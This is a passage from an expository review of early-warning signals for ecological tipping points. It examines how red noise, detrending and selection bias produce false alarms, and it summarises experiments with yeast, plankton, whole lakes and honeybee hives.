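The check fails when the shocks become more persistent. Droughts and heatwaves last, so red noise is often more realistic than white noise for an ecosystem. Morr and Boers (2023), in *Detection of Approaching Critical Transitions in Natural Systems Driven by Red Noise*, write the system as

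dX = (−kX + κU) dt, with dU = −θU dt + dW.

U is the red noise, κ is the strength with which it acts on the system, and θ is the rate at which each shock fades. Observations one time unit apart then have

variance = κ²/(2kθ(k + θ)),

autocorrelation = (k exp(−θ) − θ exp(−k))/(k − θ).

Suppose the recovery rate k stays at 0.4 while θ falls from 2 to 1, so that shocks last twice as long. Autocorrelation rises from 0.80 to 0.87 and the variance more than triples. Both changes are expected before a bifurcation, even though the system's stability has not changed. An analyst who assumed white noise would infer from the autocorrelation that recovery had slowed by more than a third.

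Swapping k and θ leaves both formulas unchanged, so real slowing can go undetected. If the recovery rate k halves from 0.8 to 0.4 while θ doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, variance and autocorrelation end at their original values. *Critical Slowing Down in Bifurcating Stochastic Partial Differential Equations with Red Noise* (2025) reports that changes in the noise can also imitate or cancel a signal in systems that vary across space.

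Morr and Boers measured how much this matters by drawing 5,000 random settings in which θ and κ drifted. For each setting, they simulated one record in which recovery slowed and one in which it did not. They judged each indicator by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen record with slowing recovery gets a higher score than a randomly chosen record without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

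Variance did worst and autocorrelation second worst. Two new estimators, one fitting the red-noise model to correlations at several lags and the other to the whole frequency spectrum, were almost perfect when the records ran right up to the bifurcation. Every method did worse with only the first 60 per cent of the approach, which is closer to the position of someone who wants a warning. Longer records made almost no difference for variance and autocorrelation, because more data only give a more precise estimate of a misleading trend.

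Because k and θ are interchangeable, the new estimators cannot distinguish from the data alone which value describes the system and which describes the noise. Morr and Boers therefore assume that shocks fade faster than the system recovers, an assumption that has to come from outside knowledge.

Interactions between variables can have the same effect as persistent noise. Take two variables that both recover at rate 1, with one feeding into the other:

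dx/dt = −x + Ky + shocks, dy/dt = −y + shocks.

With K = 0 and equal, independent white noise on both variables, x has a variance of 0.5σ² and an autocorrelation of 0.61 between observations half a time unit apart. With K = 4, the variance is nine times as large and the autocorrelation is 0.88, yet both recovery rates are still 1. Mathematicians call such lopsided systems non-normal, and a disturbance in them can grow before it fades. *Illusions of Criticality* (2024) derives the general result that variance grows with the square of the non-normality and that correlations also last longer, even with no tipping point. A society or market whose parts become more tightly coupled in one direction might therefore appear to be losing stability.

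### Trends that the analysis creates

Some false alarms come from the calculation. In the earlier example of 400 weekly measurements of a lake and 201 overlapping windows of 200 weeks, one freak reading in week 300 would produce a positive trend in variance even if nothing else changed. The first 100 windows end before that reading, and the remaining 101 include it and have a higher variance. Of the 20,100 pairs of windows, 10,100 are concordant and the rest are ties, so Kendall's tau is 0.50. A test that treated the 201 values as independent would put this more than ten standard errors from zero. *Practical Guide of Using Kendall's τ* (2020) warns that a positive tau does not show that a transition is approaching unless the analyst has established its significance.

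Poor detrending can raise both variance and autocorrelation. Suppose the true fluctuations have a variance of 1 and no autocorrelation, but the average changes faster and faster towards the end and the fitted curve does not follow it closely. If the drift left in the residuals adds 0.1 to the variance in the first window and 1 in the last, the total variance rises from 1.1 to 2. Because the drift is smooth, autocorrelation also rises, from about 0.09 to 0.5. This is one reason to try several detrending methods, as Du Plessis and colleagues recommend.

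### Slowing before harmless changes

Recovery can also slow for real without any abrupt change to follow. Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013), in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, examined a model of grazed vegetation,

dV/dt = V(1 − V/K) − cV²/(V² + 1),

where V is the amount of vegetation, c is the grazing pressure and K is the most vegetation that the land can support. With K = 10, rising pressure ends in a sudden collapse at a fold. With K = 5.2 the decline is steep but continuous, and with K = 2 it is gradual and reversible. Variance and autocorrelation rose in all three cases.

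In the gradual case, with K = 2, vegetation declines smoothly from 2 to 1 as grazing pressure rises from 0 to 1, and the recovery rate halves from 1 to 0.5. Under constant white noise, this slower recovery doubles the variance. Recovery speeds up again as grazing increases further. A land manager who took the doubled variance as a sign of collapse would be wrong, because easing the pressure at any point would bring the vegetation back along the same path.

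In the simulations, the indicators rose less steeply in the gradual case, but this difference is useful only if one already knows how steeply they should rise before a collapse. The amount of vegetation may be more informative, because it often changes little before a fold but visibly declines towards zero before a smooth extinction. Kéfi and colleagues concluded that slowing shows a growing sensitivity to disturbance, whatever kind of change follows. The evidence supports this more modest claim better than the claim that slowing is an early warning of collapse.

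In October 2026, Sanders, Kuehn and colleagues (2026), in *Early warning of critical transitions*, tried to tell gradual bifurcations from abrupt ones in advance. They used

du/dt = −ku + cu³ + noise,

where u is the displacement from equilibrium. The two kinds of bifurcation share the term −ku, which is all that the standard indicators measure. They differ in the sign of c. If c is negative, the restoring pull strengthens at large displacements and a new state grows smoothly out of the old one. If c is positive, the pull weakens with distance and the system eventually jumps. Sanders and colleagues estimated both numbers by regression and used the estimate of c to predict the type.

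With 5,000 time units of data (in units that set the noise and the cubic term to a strength of 1), the method separated the two types almost perfectly at a recovery rate of about 10, well before noise-induced jumps became a serious problem. Such a record spans 50,000 recovery times, which is more than 900 years for a lake that recovers in a week. The method was less reliable with 10 to 50 time units. With still shorter records, the AUC stayed below about 0.7 over most of the range, and with a single time unit it fell to 0.42 near the bifurcation, worse than guessing.

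Shorter records were enough close to the bifurcation, but there the system may jump by chance before reaching it. They were also enough when the researchers observed a whole spatial pattern, since each snapshot then contains many measurements. These results come from simulated data, and the regression was given the correct form of equation. The method also assumes that a bifurcation of one of these two types is coming, so it cannot rule out a smooth decline like that in the vegetation model, which has no bifurcation.

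### The prosecutor's fallacy

The most obvious way to test a warning signal is to look for it in the records of systems known to have shifted. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, argue that this can produce evidence for a signal even when it has no predictive value.

They take the name from a Californian criminal case. A prosecution witness had calculated that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description, and the court convicted a man who matched it. The state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968. Among millions of people, several may match by chance, so a person who matches may well be innocent even though any given innocent person is very unlikely to match.

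Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations that die out if they fall below a threshold. They kept every parameter constant, so no bifurcation was approaching, and chance alone drove 266 populations to collapse. For each of these, they took data ending just before the population crossed the threshold, computed variance and autocorrelation in moving windows, and measured the trends with Kendall's tau. The collapsed populations tended to show stronger upward trends than the simulations as a whole, and many had far higher tau values than surviving populations that followed the same rules.

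This happens because a stable population is pulled back towards its equilibrium, so it can escape only through an unusual string of losses in quick succession. Those losses resemble one another, which raises autocorrelation, and they carry the population far from its average, which raises variance. An analyst who selects collapsed populations therefore also selects for high autocorrelation and variance.

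Ending the record before the excursion began would remove the bias, but analysts can't tell when it began because they don't know where the equilibrium was, particularly if it may have been moving. An early cut would also discard the strongest part of a real signal. The bias depends on how much of the window the excursion fills, so it can be slight when the windows are wide and the collapse is very quick.

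These populations did collapse, but Boettiger and Hastings argue that this does not make the signal right, because at the moment of the forecast the populations were still likely to recover. Their follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), adds that any unusually large excursion raises the variance, even one that ends with a return to normal.

The argument applies to much of the historical evidence. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) repeats the warning for ancient climate records, where researchers had tested indicators on events already known to be shifts. This does not show that those signals were spurious. The bias would be small if most of the selected shifts were bifurcations, but the simulations cannot show how many were.

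### How often a warning is right

Even with an unbiased test, most warnings can be wrong if few systems are about to tip. In the earlier example of 100 lakes, 5 per cent were approaching a transition, and the signal appeared in 80 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest, so about 17 per cent of warnings were right. If the same signal is used on 1,000 systems and only 2 per cent will tip within the next ten years, it gives 16 correct warnings and 196 false ones, so about 7.5 per cent are right.

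The same signal would look excellent in a typical simulation study. Morr and Boers, like Sanders and colleagues, tested their methods on equal numbers of the two kinds of system they wanted to tell apart. With half the systems about to tip, 80 per cent of this signal's warnings would be right. Its informedness is 0.6 in both settings. Informedness is the share of transitions caught plus the share of stable systems correctly cleared, minus 1. It is a fair measure of the signal, but it does not give the chance that a particular warning is true.

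A warning that is right 7.5 per cent of the time still has some value. It raises the estimated risk almost fourfold, and the absence of a warning lowers it to about 0.5 per cent. Acting on the warning is worthwhile if the loss avoided is more than about 13 times the cost of acting, assuming the action works. Du Plessis and colleagues point out that a free and effective precaution needs no warning, because one could take it anyway. They also insist on a deadline, such as the ten years above, because nobody can disprove a forecast that a system will tip at some unspecified time.

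Defenders of the signals have proposed several ways to reduce false alarms. Kéfi and colleagues recommend requiring different indicators to agree. If two indicators each had the error rates above and their errors were independent, both would give a warning in 64 per cent of the systems about to tip and in 4 per cent of the others. About a quarter of these joint warnings would be right. But variance and autocorrelation are calculated from the same record, and persistent noise raises both, so their errors are far from independent. Agreement between indicators from separate measurements, or between time series and spatial patterns, would be stronger evidence.

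Analysts can also test the trend against surrogate data. In the most common method, they break the residuals down into waves of different frequencies, shift each wave's timing at random without changing its size, and add the waves back together. The result has the same overall variance and autocorrelation as the original, but the random shifts scramble any steady change in either over time. The analysts make many surrogates and compute Kendall's tau for each, using the same overlapping windows. If the real tau exceeds 97.5 per cent of the surrogate values, chance alone would produce a trend that strong about one time in 40.

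This handles the overlap between windows well, because the surrogates' windows overlap too. It also changes the arithmetic. The table assumes that 2 per cent of systems will tip. Its last two rows combine a false-alarm rate of 2.5 per cent with the approximate detection rates that van der Bolt and colleagues found for fast and slow systems.

| Rule for issuing a warning | Transitions caught | False-alarm rate | Warnings that are right |
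|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 80% | 20% | 7.5% |
| Two indicators with independent errors | 64% | 4% | 25% |
| Surrogate test, fast system | 90% | 2.5% | 42% |
| Surrogate test, slow system | 40% | 2.5% | 25% |

The figures in the last two rows are optimistic, because the 2.5 per cent holds only if the stable systems resemble the surrogates, whose statistical properties do not drift. If shocks grow stronger or more persistent, the test can flag a stable system far more often than that. The change it detects is real but is not a loss of stability. The choice of surrogate also matters. Du Plessis and colleagues cite work by Ben-Yami and colleagues suggesting that, for records with gaps, surrogates from a simple autoregressive model may be more suitable than those made from scrambled waves.

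A stricter approach is to fit a model of an approaching fold and test whether its drift towards the threshold differs from zero. When Boettiger and Hastings did this for their 266 chance collapses, none of the estimates differed from zero. The model describes a specific pattern of change, whereas any upward trend gives a positive Kendall's tau. They caution that the approach is not immune to the fallacy, and it depends on choosing the right model.

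Boettiger and Hastings see replication as the only real solution to selection bias. In an experiment, researchers can push some copies of a system towards a threshold, leave others alone, and count the signals in all of them, including the ones that never collapse.

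## Controlled experiments with yeast, plankton and a whole lake

Between 2010 and 2012, three groups published experiments in which they pushed laboratory populations towards collapse and looked for early-warning signals. A fourth group did the same to the food web of an entire lake. All four groups knew what was causing the change because they controlled it.

### Water fleas with less and less food

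In *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*, Drake and Griffen (2010) studied populations of water fleas, which are small crustaceans. They gave some populations less and less food until the animals died out, and kept reference populations whose food they did not cut. Food was the control parameter and the number of animals was the state variable. Four statistical indicators changed as early as 110 days, or about eight generations, before the transition. Two indices that combined indicators predicted it better.

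The signals were much less clear without the reference populations. The water flea populations were still going through temporary ups and downs when their food began to decline, and these could hide the effect of the shortage. Suppose the variance of an undisturbed population falls from 10 to 4 as it settles down, and slowing recovery adds 5 in a population short of food. An analyst who watched only the underfed population would see its variance fall from 10 to 9 and miss the warning. Comparing it with a reference population at 4 would reveal the increase.

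### Cyanobacteria in strong light

Cyanobacteria need light, but too much of it inhibits their growth. A dense culture shades itself, so when strong light kills some cells, the survivors receive more light, and above a critical light level the whole population collapses. In *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, Veraart, Faassen and colleagues (2012) used light as the control parameter. They disturbed the population slightly and measured how quickly it recovered, as Wissel had proposed in 1984. Over a wide range of conditions, recovery slowed as the light approached the critical level.

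The autocorrelation of the population's small fluctuations also rose. This is useful evidence because the experiment compared the indirect indicator with the recovery rate it is supposed to represent, in the same living system. Veraart and colleagues concluded that chance makes the timing of the collapse unpredictable, but that the indicators might be used to rank systems from resilient to fragile.

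A later experiment complicates even the ranking. *Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population* describes light-stressed cyanobacteria that had two alternative states, as the theory requires, but also adapted physiologically to strong light. If organisms become more tolerant while the pressure on them rises, the tipping point can move, and a distance to it measured at the start no longer applies.

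### Yeast and a mapped threshold

Neither of the first two experiments located its tipping point directly, and the water fleas had probably died out through a smooth, transcritical bifurcation rather than a fold. Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) raised both objections in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* and chose an organism for which they could map a fold experimentally.

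Budding yeast breaks down sucrose outside its cells, so each cell lives partly on sugar its neighbours have released. In the experiment, yeast grew about 40 per cent faster at intermediate densities than at low ones. Every day the researchers moved a small fraction of each culture into fresh medium. The control parameter was the dilution factor, which acts like a death rate. At a factor of 750, one cell in 750 was transferred to the next day's culture.

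Dai and colleagues started cultures at many different densities under eight dilution factors and recorded which ones survived. At a factor of 250, every population survived. Between 500 and 1,600, populations survived only if they started above a critical density. At higher factors, they always collapsed. The critical density is the unstable equilibrium, and it moved towards the stable equilibrium as the dilution factor rose.

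To measure the indicators, the researchers held populations at fixed dilution factors, waited for them to settle, and tracked at least 46 replicates for five days. The standard deviation of the population density was more than twice as large close to the tipping point as it was far from it, and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was more than four times as large. Both began to rise substantially at a dilution factor of around 1,000.

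Slowing appeared later, at factors above 1,200, where the autocorrelation time, which in theory equals the recovery time, rose from less than two days to more than a week. For daily measurements, that corresponds to a rise in lag-1 autocorrelation from below 0.61 to above 0.87. Skewness did not change systematically. Simulations suggested that the sample was too small to reveal a change, and that skewness should shrink in this system because both sides of the bowl flatten.

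Because the dilution factor stayed fixed in each culture, these results show how far from the tipping point the warning appeared, not how many days ahead. The warning time for a real population would depend on how fast its conditions worsened. The two measures of variation also imply that the mean density had fallen by roughly half, so a simple cell count would have shown that something was wrong.

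Replicates made the measurement far easier than it would be in the field. Dai and colleagues could subtract each day's average across the replicates instead of fitting a smooth curve to a single record. With 46 populations and five days, they also had at least 184 pairs of successive daily values. An observer with one population would need about six months of daily counts under constant conditions to collect as many.

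In a separate test, the researchers exposed populations to salt for one day at four dilution factors from 250 to 825. Populations recovered at the lower factors and died out at the higher ones. Yet the fluctuations did not begin to grow substantially until the dilution factor reached about 1,000. A system can therefore become vulnerable to a large shock before its small fluctuations give much warning.

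Adding a second population weakened the evidence for slowing. *Dynamics of a producer-parasite ecosystem on the brink of collapse* (2013) describes cultures in which parasites lived alongside the producers of the sugar. As the dilution factor rose, the coefficient of variation increased sharply in both populations, even though the producers' average density was also increasing. Neither return time nor lag-1 autocorrelation rose significantly. The sample was relatively small, so the experiment may have missed slowing that was present. Alternatively, the slowest direction of recovery may have barely involved some of the populations, as Boerlijst and colleagues found in their predator–prey model.

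### Peter Lake and Paul Lake

Peter Lake (2.7 hectares) and Paul Lake (1.7 hectares), in Michigan's Upper Peninsula, were two basins of a single hourglass-shaped lake until an earthen dike separated them. Ecologists have used them as a pair for decades, changing one and leaving the other alone.

*Passing the point of no return* (Seekell, 2016) explains why such a lake could have two states. Sunfish compete with young largemouth bass, and adult bass keep sunfish numbers down. If sunfish are plentiful, few young bass reach adulthood, leaving too few adults to control the sunfish. If adult bass are plentiful, sunfish stay scarce and more young bass survive. In 2008, sunfish and other small fish dominated Peter Lake, while bass dominated Paul Lake.

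Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, set out to push Peter Lake into the bass-dominated state. It had about 39 adult bass in early 2008, whereas Paul Lake had between 200 and 330 during the study. The team first added 1,200 golden shiners to strengthen the small fish's dominance, then added 12 adult bass in July 2008, 15 in June 2009 and 15 in July 2009. The bass bred well in 2009, and by late August the lake held an estimated 1,281 young bass. Pressure on the food web therefore increased in steps and then surged, whereas in most simulations it increases smoothly.

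The researchers expected that as bass ate the small fish or drove them into hiding, larger zooplankton would increase and graze more heavily on the algae, and both populations would begin to oscillate. A model of the lake had predicted that warning signals would appear after the first addition of bass.

During the summers of 2008 to 2010, the team trapped fish, weighed zooplankton and sampled chlorophyll every day in both lakes. Floating sensors also recorded chlorophyll every five minutes. The team calculated most of the indicators from the preceding 28 days of daily chlorophyll measurements, so each summer's first values came four weeks after sampling began. Windows shorter than about 20 days gave erratic results.

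The table shows when Carpenter and colleagues reported signals in Peter Lake.

| Indicator | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of chlorophyll | None reported | High for most of the summer | High early in the summer |
| Recovery rate of chlorophyll | None reported | Near zero, 4–29 July | Near zero until 25 July |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation of chlorophyll | None reported | Near 1, about 29 June to 3 August | Near 1 until about 29 July |
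| Skewness of chlorophyll | None reported | High at times | Swung between low and high |
| Slow fluctuations of chlorophyll relative to fast ones | Raised late in the summer | Raised for much of the summer | Raised in the first half |
| Patchiness of small fish | Occasional | Occasional | More frequent and longer |

By about 18 August 2010, the two lakes had similar small-fish numbers, zooplankton biomass and chlorophyll. The autocorrelation of chlorophyll had approached 1 almost 14 months earlier, in late June 2009. Seekell, who worked on the experiment, reports signals in small-fish abundance, zooplankton biomass and algae up to a year and a half before the tipping point. There were no such signals in Paul Lake, the reference lake. Fish patchiness could not be compared between the lakes, however, because traps in Paul Lake caught too few fish to calculate it.

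Paul Lake had the same weather as Peter Lake without showing the same signals, which is good evidence that weather did not cause them. Peter Lake was also not naturally more variable than Paul Lake. In each of the three years before the experiment, its chlorophyll had varied less, relative to the mean, than Paul Lake's. But the evidence comes from one manipulated lake, and five of the six rows in the table describe the same chlorophyll record. Recovery rate and autocorrelation are almost the same calculation, so their agreement adds little evidence.

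It is less clear that the signals came from critical slowing down. Carpenter and colleagues calculated the indicators from the chlorophyll concentrations themselves, which were oscillating strongly in 2009 and early 2010. A large swing that lasts most of a 28-day window raises both variance and autocorrelation, even if recovery from small shocks has not slowed. The researchers expected the transition to involve such oscillations but acknowledge that they do not know its precise mechanism.

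Researchers tested whether simpler processes could explain the lake records by removing ordinary autocorrelation and clustered bursts of variance, then looking for remaining structure. The probability of finding so much structure by chance was 0.011 for Peter Lake and 0.184 for Paul Lake. This supports nonlinear dynamics in Peter Lake, though many kinds of nonlinear system could produce that result.

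Seekell regards the clustered bursts as the best indicator. A test for them gave a warning throughout the summer before the shift, and it was the most powerful of the indicators the team tried and the best at avoiding false positives. The test also has its own threshold, so a reference lake is less necessary. But linear systems can produce such bursts when no regime shift is approaching, so Carpenter and colleagues removed them before their own test.

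The lead time of more than a year also needs careful interpretation because it is measured to the end of the transition. Most of the signals appeared in the summer of 2009, when the food web was already reorganising. Carpenter and colleagues describe the warnings as visible while the transition was under way, and they did not design the experiment to test whether anyone could still have reversed it.

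### Stopping a bloom

In 2015 the researchers tried to reverse a different transition, a bloom of cyanobacteria (Pace and colleagues, 2017, *Reversal of a Cyanobacterial Bloom in Response to Early Warnings*). They fertilised Peter Lake to cause the bloom and planned to stop once the indicators had risen by an amount set in advance. Paul Lake received no fertiliser, and a third lake received it continuously.

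According to Batt, Eason and Garmestani (2019), in *Time scale of resilience loss*, the team began adding nitrogen and about 80 grams of phosphorus (3 milligrams per square metre) to Peter Lake each day from 1 June. They stopped on 29 June, when rising autocorrelation and other signals had crossed the limits. Algal pigments, dissolved oxygen and acidity soon returned to levels like those in Paul Lake. The lake that was still receiving fertiliser had a large bloom.

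*Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms* (Samarrai, 2017) reports that the warnings came more than two weeks before the bloom. That was enough time because the researchers could stop the cause in a day. Managers cannot stop phosphorus from farmland that quickly, and Lake Veluwe took 17 years to clear completely after they cut its phosphorus load.

The rapid recovery also makes it unclear what kind of transition the researchers prevented. If Peter Lake had already crossed a fold, stopping the fertiliser should not have brought it back so easily. They may have stopped adding it before the lake reached a fold, or the lake may not have had one. Batt and colleagues compare the bloom to a Hopf bifurcation, the onset of oscillation.

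The comparison between the lakes also does not isolate the value of the signals, because less fertiliser would probably have meant fewer algae even if the team had stopped on a random date. The trial shows that a rule based on the indicators can lead to action early enough, but testing whether it works better than a simpler rule, such as stopping when chlorophyll reaches a fixed level, would need more lakes. Pace and colleagues consider it safer to keep excess nutrients out of lakes in the first place.

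### False alarms in the lake experiments

Repeated experiments give a better idea of how reliable the signals are. For *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* (2017), Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues fertilised whole lakes in six trials, each covering one lake for one summer, and blooms followed in five. They monitored the standard deviation and autocorrelation of algal pigments and dissolved oxygen, and used a statistical method to detect when these departed substantially from the values in a reference lake.

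At least one indicator gave a warning before chlorophyll peaked in all but one case, and larger blooms had more warnings. Lead times ranged from 1 to 61 days, and one day is too short for most responses. Counting a warning from any one indicator as a success also makes success easier. Two statistics calculated for two variables give four chances of an alarm. If each had a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm and their errors were independent, there would be at least one false alarm in 34 per cent of lakes with no bloom approaching.

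*Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics* deals with this problem by counting alarms both when researchers were pushing a lake towards a bloom and when they were not. It combines a new fertilisation experiment with data from earlier ones. The alarm rate for standard deviation was 2.5 to 8.3 times as high in lakes on the way to a bloom as in the others. Autocorrelation did not give more true alarms than false ones for any variable.

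The second result is a problem for the theory and for the 2015 trial, in which rising autocorrelation helped prompt the decision to stop. By Ditlevsen and Johnsen's check, a rise in standard deviation without a rise in autocorrelation suggests stronger shocks. A simpler explanation in a fertilised lake is that larger populations of algae tend to fluctuate by larger amounts. Standard deviation may therefore be useful for warning of blooms for reasons that have little to do with critical slowing down.

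Sampling frequency probably does not explain the failure. Batt and colleagues recalculated the autocorrelation from the 2015 trial over a range of time scales, and the difference between Peter Lake and Paul Lake increased sharply at all of them. However, the signal did not recur reliably in other summers.

Spatial signals have been just as inconsistent. In *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017) found that variance and correlation between different parts of the lake rose in a fertilised lake before a bloom but not in an unfertilised one. In the later experiment described in *Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics*, similar measures gave little or no warning.

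The yeast and cyanobacteria experiments are strong evidence that slowing is real, and that researchers can measure it when they know the cause and change it gradually. The lake experiments show that useful warnings are possible outdoors, but Carpenter and colleagues deliberately made the conditions as favourable as they could. They knew which lake would change, chose a variable that would respond strongly, sampled it often and could compare the lake with an almost matching one beside it.

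Suppose someone monitored lakes without that knowledge and got the same alarm rates for standard deviation. If half the lakes were heading for a bloom, between 71 and 89 per cent of the alarms would be right. If only 5 per cent were, the figure would be between 12 and 30 per cent. A manager cannot tell from the experiments which of these cases applies, because the researchers decided how many lakes to fertilise.

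## Long-term records from lakes and beehives

An analyst working with monitoring records is closer to an ecosystem manager's position than an experimenter is, because nobody chose in advance which ecosystems would shift. But someone has to decide afterwards which changes were critical transitions, and every indicator's score depends on that decision. Experimenters can largely avoid this problem.

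### Flickering in lake sediment

Erhai Lake, in south-western China, became eutrophic (rich in nutrients and algae) around 2001. *Flickering gives early warning signals of a critical transition to a eutrophic lake state* (Wang, Dearing and colleagues, 2012) reconstructed the lake's history from diatoms, algae whose glassy shells survive in mud. Variance began to rise 10 to 30 years before the shift, while autocorrelation and skewness fell. A mathematical model of the lake produced the same combination.

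Slower recovery should have raised the autocorrelation, so Wang and colleagues attributed the pattern to flickering, in which a lake jumps back and forth between states. Flickering can lower both autocorrelation and skewness when samples are years apart and the lake is often in each state. This is encouraging for managers with sparse data, because samples too far apart to show how quickly a lake recovers can still reveal jumps between states.

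However, it is easy to fit this pattern to a record once the shift is known. In the lake model of Dakos and colleagues, flickering raised autocorrelation and skewness, so an analyst could read a change in either direction as a warning. Sediment can also create a trend on its own, because slices of equal thickness may cover different numbers of years. If older slices each average four independent years and recent ones cover a single year, the recent slices will have four times the variance even if the lake has not changed. Researchers also cannot estimate a false-alarm rate from a single lake that did shift.

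### Nine lakes and the problem of labelling them

*Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems* (Gsell et al., 2016) tested four common indicators on five freshwater ecosystems that had shifted for reasons ecologists understood. Most of the ecosystems showed at least one signal, sometimes well in advance, but the four indicators seldom agreed. This test, too, included no stable ecosystems.

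In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) included stable systems. They used plankton records from nine lakes in Europe, Asia and North America, and judged each lake's phytoplankton (algae) and zooplankton separately. A change had to meet three conditions to count as a critical transition.

1. The yearly plankton density jumped between two neighbouring years, so that a broken curve described the record better than a continuous one.
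2. A matching break appeared when they plotted density against an index of water temperature, nitrate and phosphorus. A small change in conditions had therefore gone with a large change in plankton.
3. The densities fell into two clusters over the whole record.

They also looked for hysteresis, which would appear as two different plankton densities under the same conditions. Four of the 18 plankton groups, each from a different lake, met this criterion: the phytoplankton of Lake Kinneret and Lake Washington, and the zooplankton of Lake Kasumigaura and Lake Monona.

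For Lake Mendota, in Wisconsin, the definition determined whether a warning counted as correct. Earlier studies had identified a regime shift there, and the lake's zooplankton did change abruptly, but the environmental index had no matching break. A warning before that change therefore counted as a false alarm, though it would have been a success in a test of regime shifts in general.

O'Brien and colleagues call their classification a best guess. Hysteresis is visible only if the pressure on a lake has at least partly eased, so a lake under steadily rising pressure can pass through a fold without leaving evidence of one. They also grouped smooth bifurcations with the changes that were not critical transitions. Recovery slows before many smooth bifurcations too, so some of the false alarms may have been correct detections of slowing.

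The team then tested the indicators on individual genera of plankton. This gave 44 series from the four groups with critical transitions and 242 from the others, all cut off before any shift. A rule that never gave a warning would have been right for 85 per cent of these series, so the table lists hits and false alarms separately. It covers the indicator that did best overall, which finds the mixture of genera with the strongest autocorrelation, and EWSNet, a neural network trained on simulated transitions.

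| Method | Data | Transitions caught | False-alarm rate | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best combined indicator | Monthly | 62% | 51% | 0.11 |
| Best combined indicator | Yearly | 70% | 48% | 0.22 |
| EWSNet, original values | Monthly | 92% | 80% | 0.12 |
| EWSNet, original values | Yearly | 88% | 94% | −0.06 |
| EWSNet, rescaled values | Monthly | 12% | 23% | −0.11 |
| EWSNet, rescaled values | Yearly | 8% | 3% | 0.05 |

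EWSNet nearly always gave a warning, but seldom did once the data were rescaled to a common range. Either way, it was not much better than guessing. If 5 per cent of lakes were approaching a transition, a warning from the best indicator on yearly data would raise the estimated risk to only about 7 per cent.

Even these figures overstate performance, because O'Brien and colleagues chose the detrending for each method by how well it worked on the lakes with transitions, and the best indicator was picked from about 20. The figures are also uncertain, because the 44 series came from only four lakes, and genera in the same lake share the same weather and nutrients.

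The standard method, a moving window over one variable, gave the correct answer for only 29 per cent of the yearly series (95 per cent interval: 14 to 51 per cent). The median record lasted 17 years, so a window of half that length held about eight observations. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes warn that many monitoring programmes produce records too short or too coarse for reliable detection. Combining several variables and keeping all past data in the window raised the figure to 71 per cent, but the interval (47 to 87 per cent) still included 50 per cent.

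### Honeybees: from model to hive

The honeybee study by Proverbio and colleagues is the most complete of these tests because it covers plausibility, detectability and predictive utility in turn. It starts with individual bees, using a published network of the influences on a bee's health. The feedbacks in that network could produce two stable states, but nobody could monitor a bee's approach to a shift between them because every reliable way to measure a bee's health kills it.

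For the colony, they used a model that divides the bees into H hive bees and F foragers:

dH/dt = L(H + F)/(w + H + F) − R,

dF/dt = R − mF,

where R = H(α − σF/(H + F)) is the number of hive bees that become foragers each day. The queen lays up to L eggs a day, and w determines how large a colony must be to raise most of them. Hive bees become foragers at a rate of at most α, and σ measures how strongly existing foragers hold them back. The control parameter is m, the foragers' death rate.

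With the values that Proverbio and colleagues used, the colony dies out when m reaches about 0.355 per day. The transition is transcritical, so recovery slows as the colony shrinks smoothly towards zero. The equations give a colony of about 7,400 bees at m = 0.25 and fewer than 300 at m = 0.35. Two more detailed models, one with food stores and one with extra deaths among young bees, have the same kind of transition. The standard signals are therefore plausible, but a beekeeper who could count the bees would have little need for them because the falling count would already show the decline.

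Proverbio and colleagues simulated the colony for 10,000 days at each of ten death rates between 0.25 and 0.35 to test whether variance and autocorrelation rose detectably from one death rate to the next. Both rose, but the trends became statistically significant only with about 1,600 days of data at each death rate and samples less than 100 days apart. With 365 days of data, no lasting significant trend appeared at any sampling frequency.

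Even the one-year test used ten years of data in all, one year at each of ten constant death rates, whereas mites and the viruses they carry can destroy a real colony within one or two years. The model colony's slow recovery helps explain the result. The paper gives recovery rates of 0.078 to 0.056 per day, but its equations and parameter values imply about 0.013 at m = 0.25 and less than 0.001 at m = 0.35. Recovery would then take about 75 days at the lower death rate and more than three years at the higher one, so a year of data would cover at most five recoveries.

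The field data came from ten hives in northern Italy between August and November 2018. Researchers had treated five of the hives, in one apiary, against *Varroa* mites. The other five were untreated and 4 kilometres away. Four of the untreated colonies collapsed, while the fifth and all the treated colonies survived. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes. Bees keep a healthy hive near 35°C in summer, so the researchers used temperature as a substitute for colony strength, which they could estimate only about once a month.

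For each hive, they removed the slow trend, computed the indicators from all the data up to each date, and measured how consistently each indicator rose or, for mean temperature, fell. The table gives the AUC for telling collapsing colonies from survivors, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Indicator | Daily averages | 20-minute data |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
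| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Daily minimum temperature | Not tested | 0.48 |
| Share of slow fluctuations (spectral slope) | Not tested | 0.50 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the colonies that collapsed, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in the survivors. Mean temperature was a slightly better predictor of collapse. The daily minimum, which Colin and colleagues (2025) had found promising in other hives, did no better than chance.

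Ten hives are too few to rank the indicators. If each colony counts once, a useless indicator tested on four collapses and six survivors would typically score within about 0.2 of 0.5, as every indicator in the table does. The study therefore gives no good evidence that any indicator works, though some may still be moderately useful.

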